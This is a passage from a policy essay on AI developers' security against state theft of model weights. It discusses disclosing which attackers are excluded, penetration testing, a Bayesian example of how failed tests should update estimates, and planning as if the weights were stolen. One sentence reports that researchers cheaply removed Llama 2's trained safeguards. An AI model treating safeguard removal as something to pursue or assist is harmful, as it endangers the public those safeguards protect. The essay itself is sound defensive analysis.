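The easiest way to avoid false confidence is to name the attackers that a defence doesn't cover. Anthropic did this for ASL-3, though some of the detail about insiders was in a footnote. Its 2026 policy also requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, which will discuss gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Naming the excluded attackers tells a top-tier state little, because it can find out for itself whether it can get in. This works only if decision-makers hear about the exclusion, so a company that tells a minister it has reached ASL-3 should add in the same sentence that this doesn't cover a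 targeted attack by a state.

Companies can also hire outsiders to attack them. Anthropic uses commercial penetration testers, but few such firms can imitate a state with a stock of zero-days and years to prepare. Thiergart suggested that the American intelligence community should test AI companies' defences. Mitch and colleagues propose giving developers more access to government penetration testing, and one regime they outline would use independent government tests to help check companies' compliance.

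A test by a team weaker than a top-tier state can create false confidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that such a state could steal its weights. It hires a team that would have a 30% chance of finding a way in if the state could, and no chance if the state couldn't. If the team fails, the company should lower its estimate only to about 86%. If the team's chance had been 80% instead of 30%, its failure should lower the estimate to about 64%. A company that reports that testers found no way in should therefore also say how capable they were and how long they had.

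The most demanding proposal is for the company to assume that a top-tier state can obtain the weights, and to decide whether the model would still be worth building if a rival government had a copy without the safeguards. Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars removing the safeguards trained into Meta's Llama 2.

Governments could plan on the same assumption. Anthropic intends to identify the most worrying routes to new biological weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. These preparations would help whether an attacker had stolen a model, downloaded one or used none.

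This assumption protects against the first kind of false confidence better than any audit, because the decision to build no longer depends on how good the defences are. But it doesn't force a company to stop. Anthropic's 2026 policy shows that a developer can recognise a gap in its security and still go ahead because of competition. A company could also use the assumption as an excuse to neglect its defences, which would let in the criminals and weaker states that quick measures are good at stopping.
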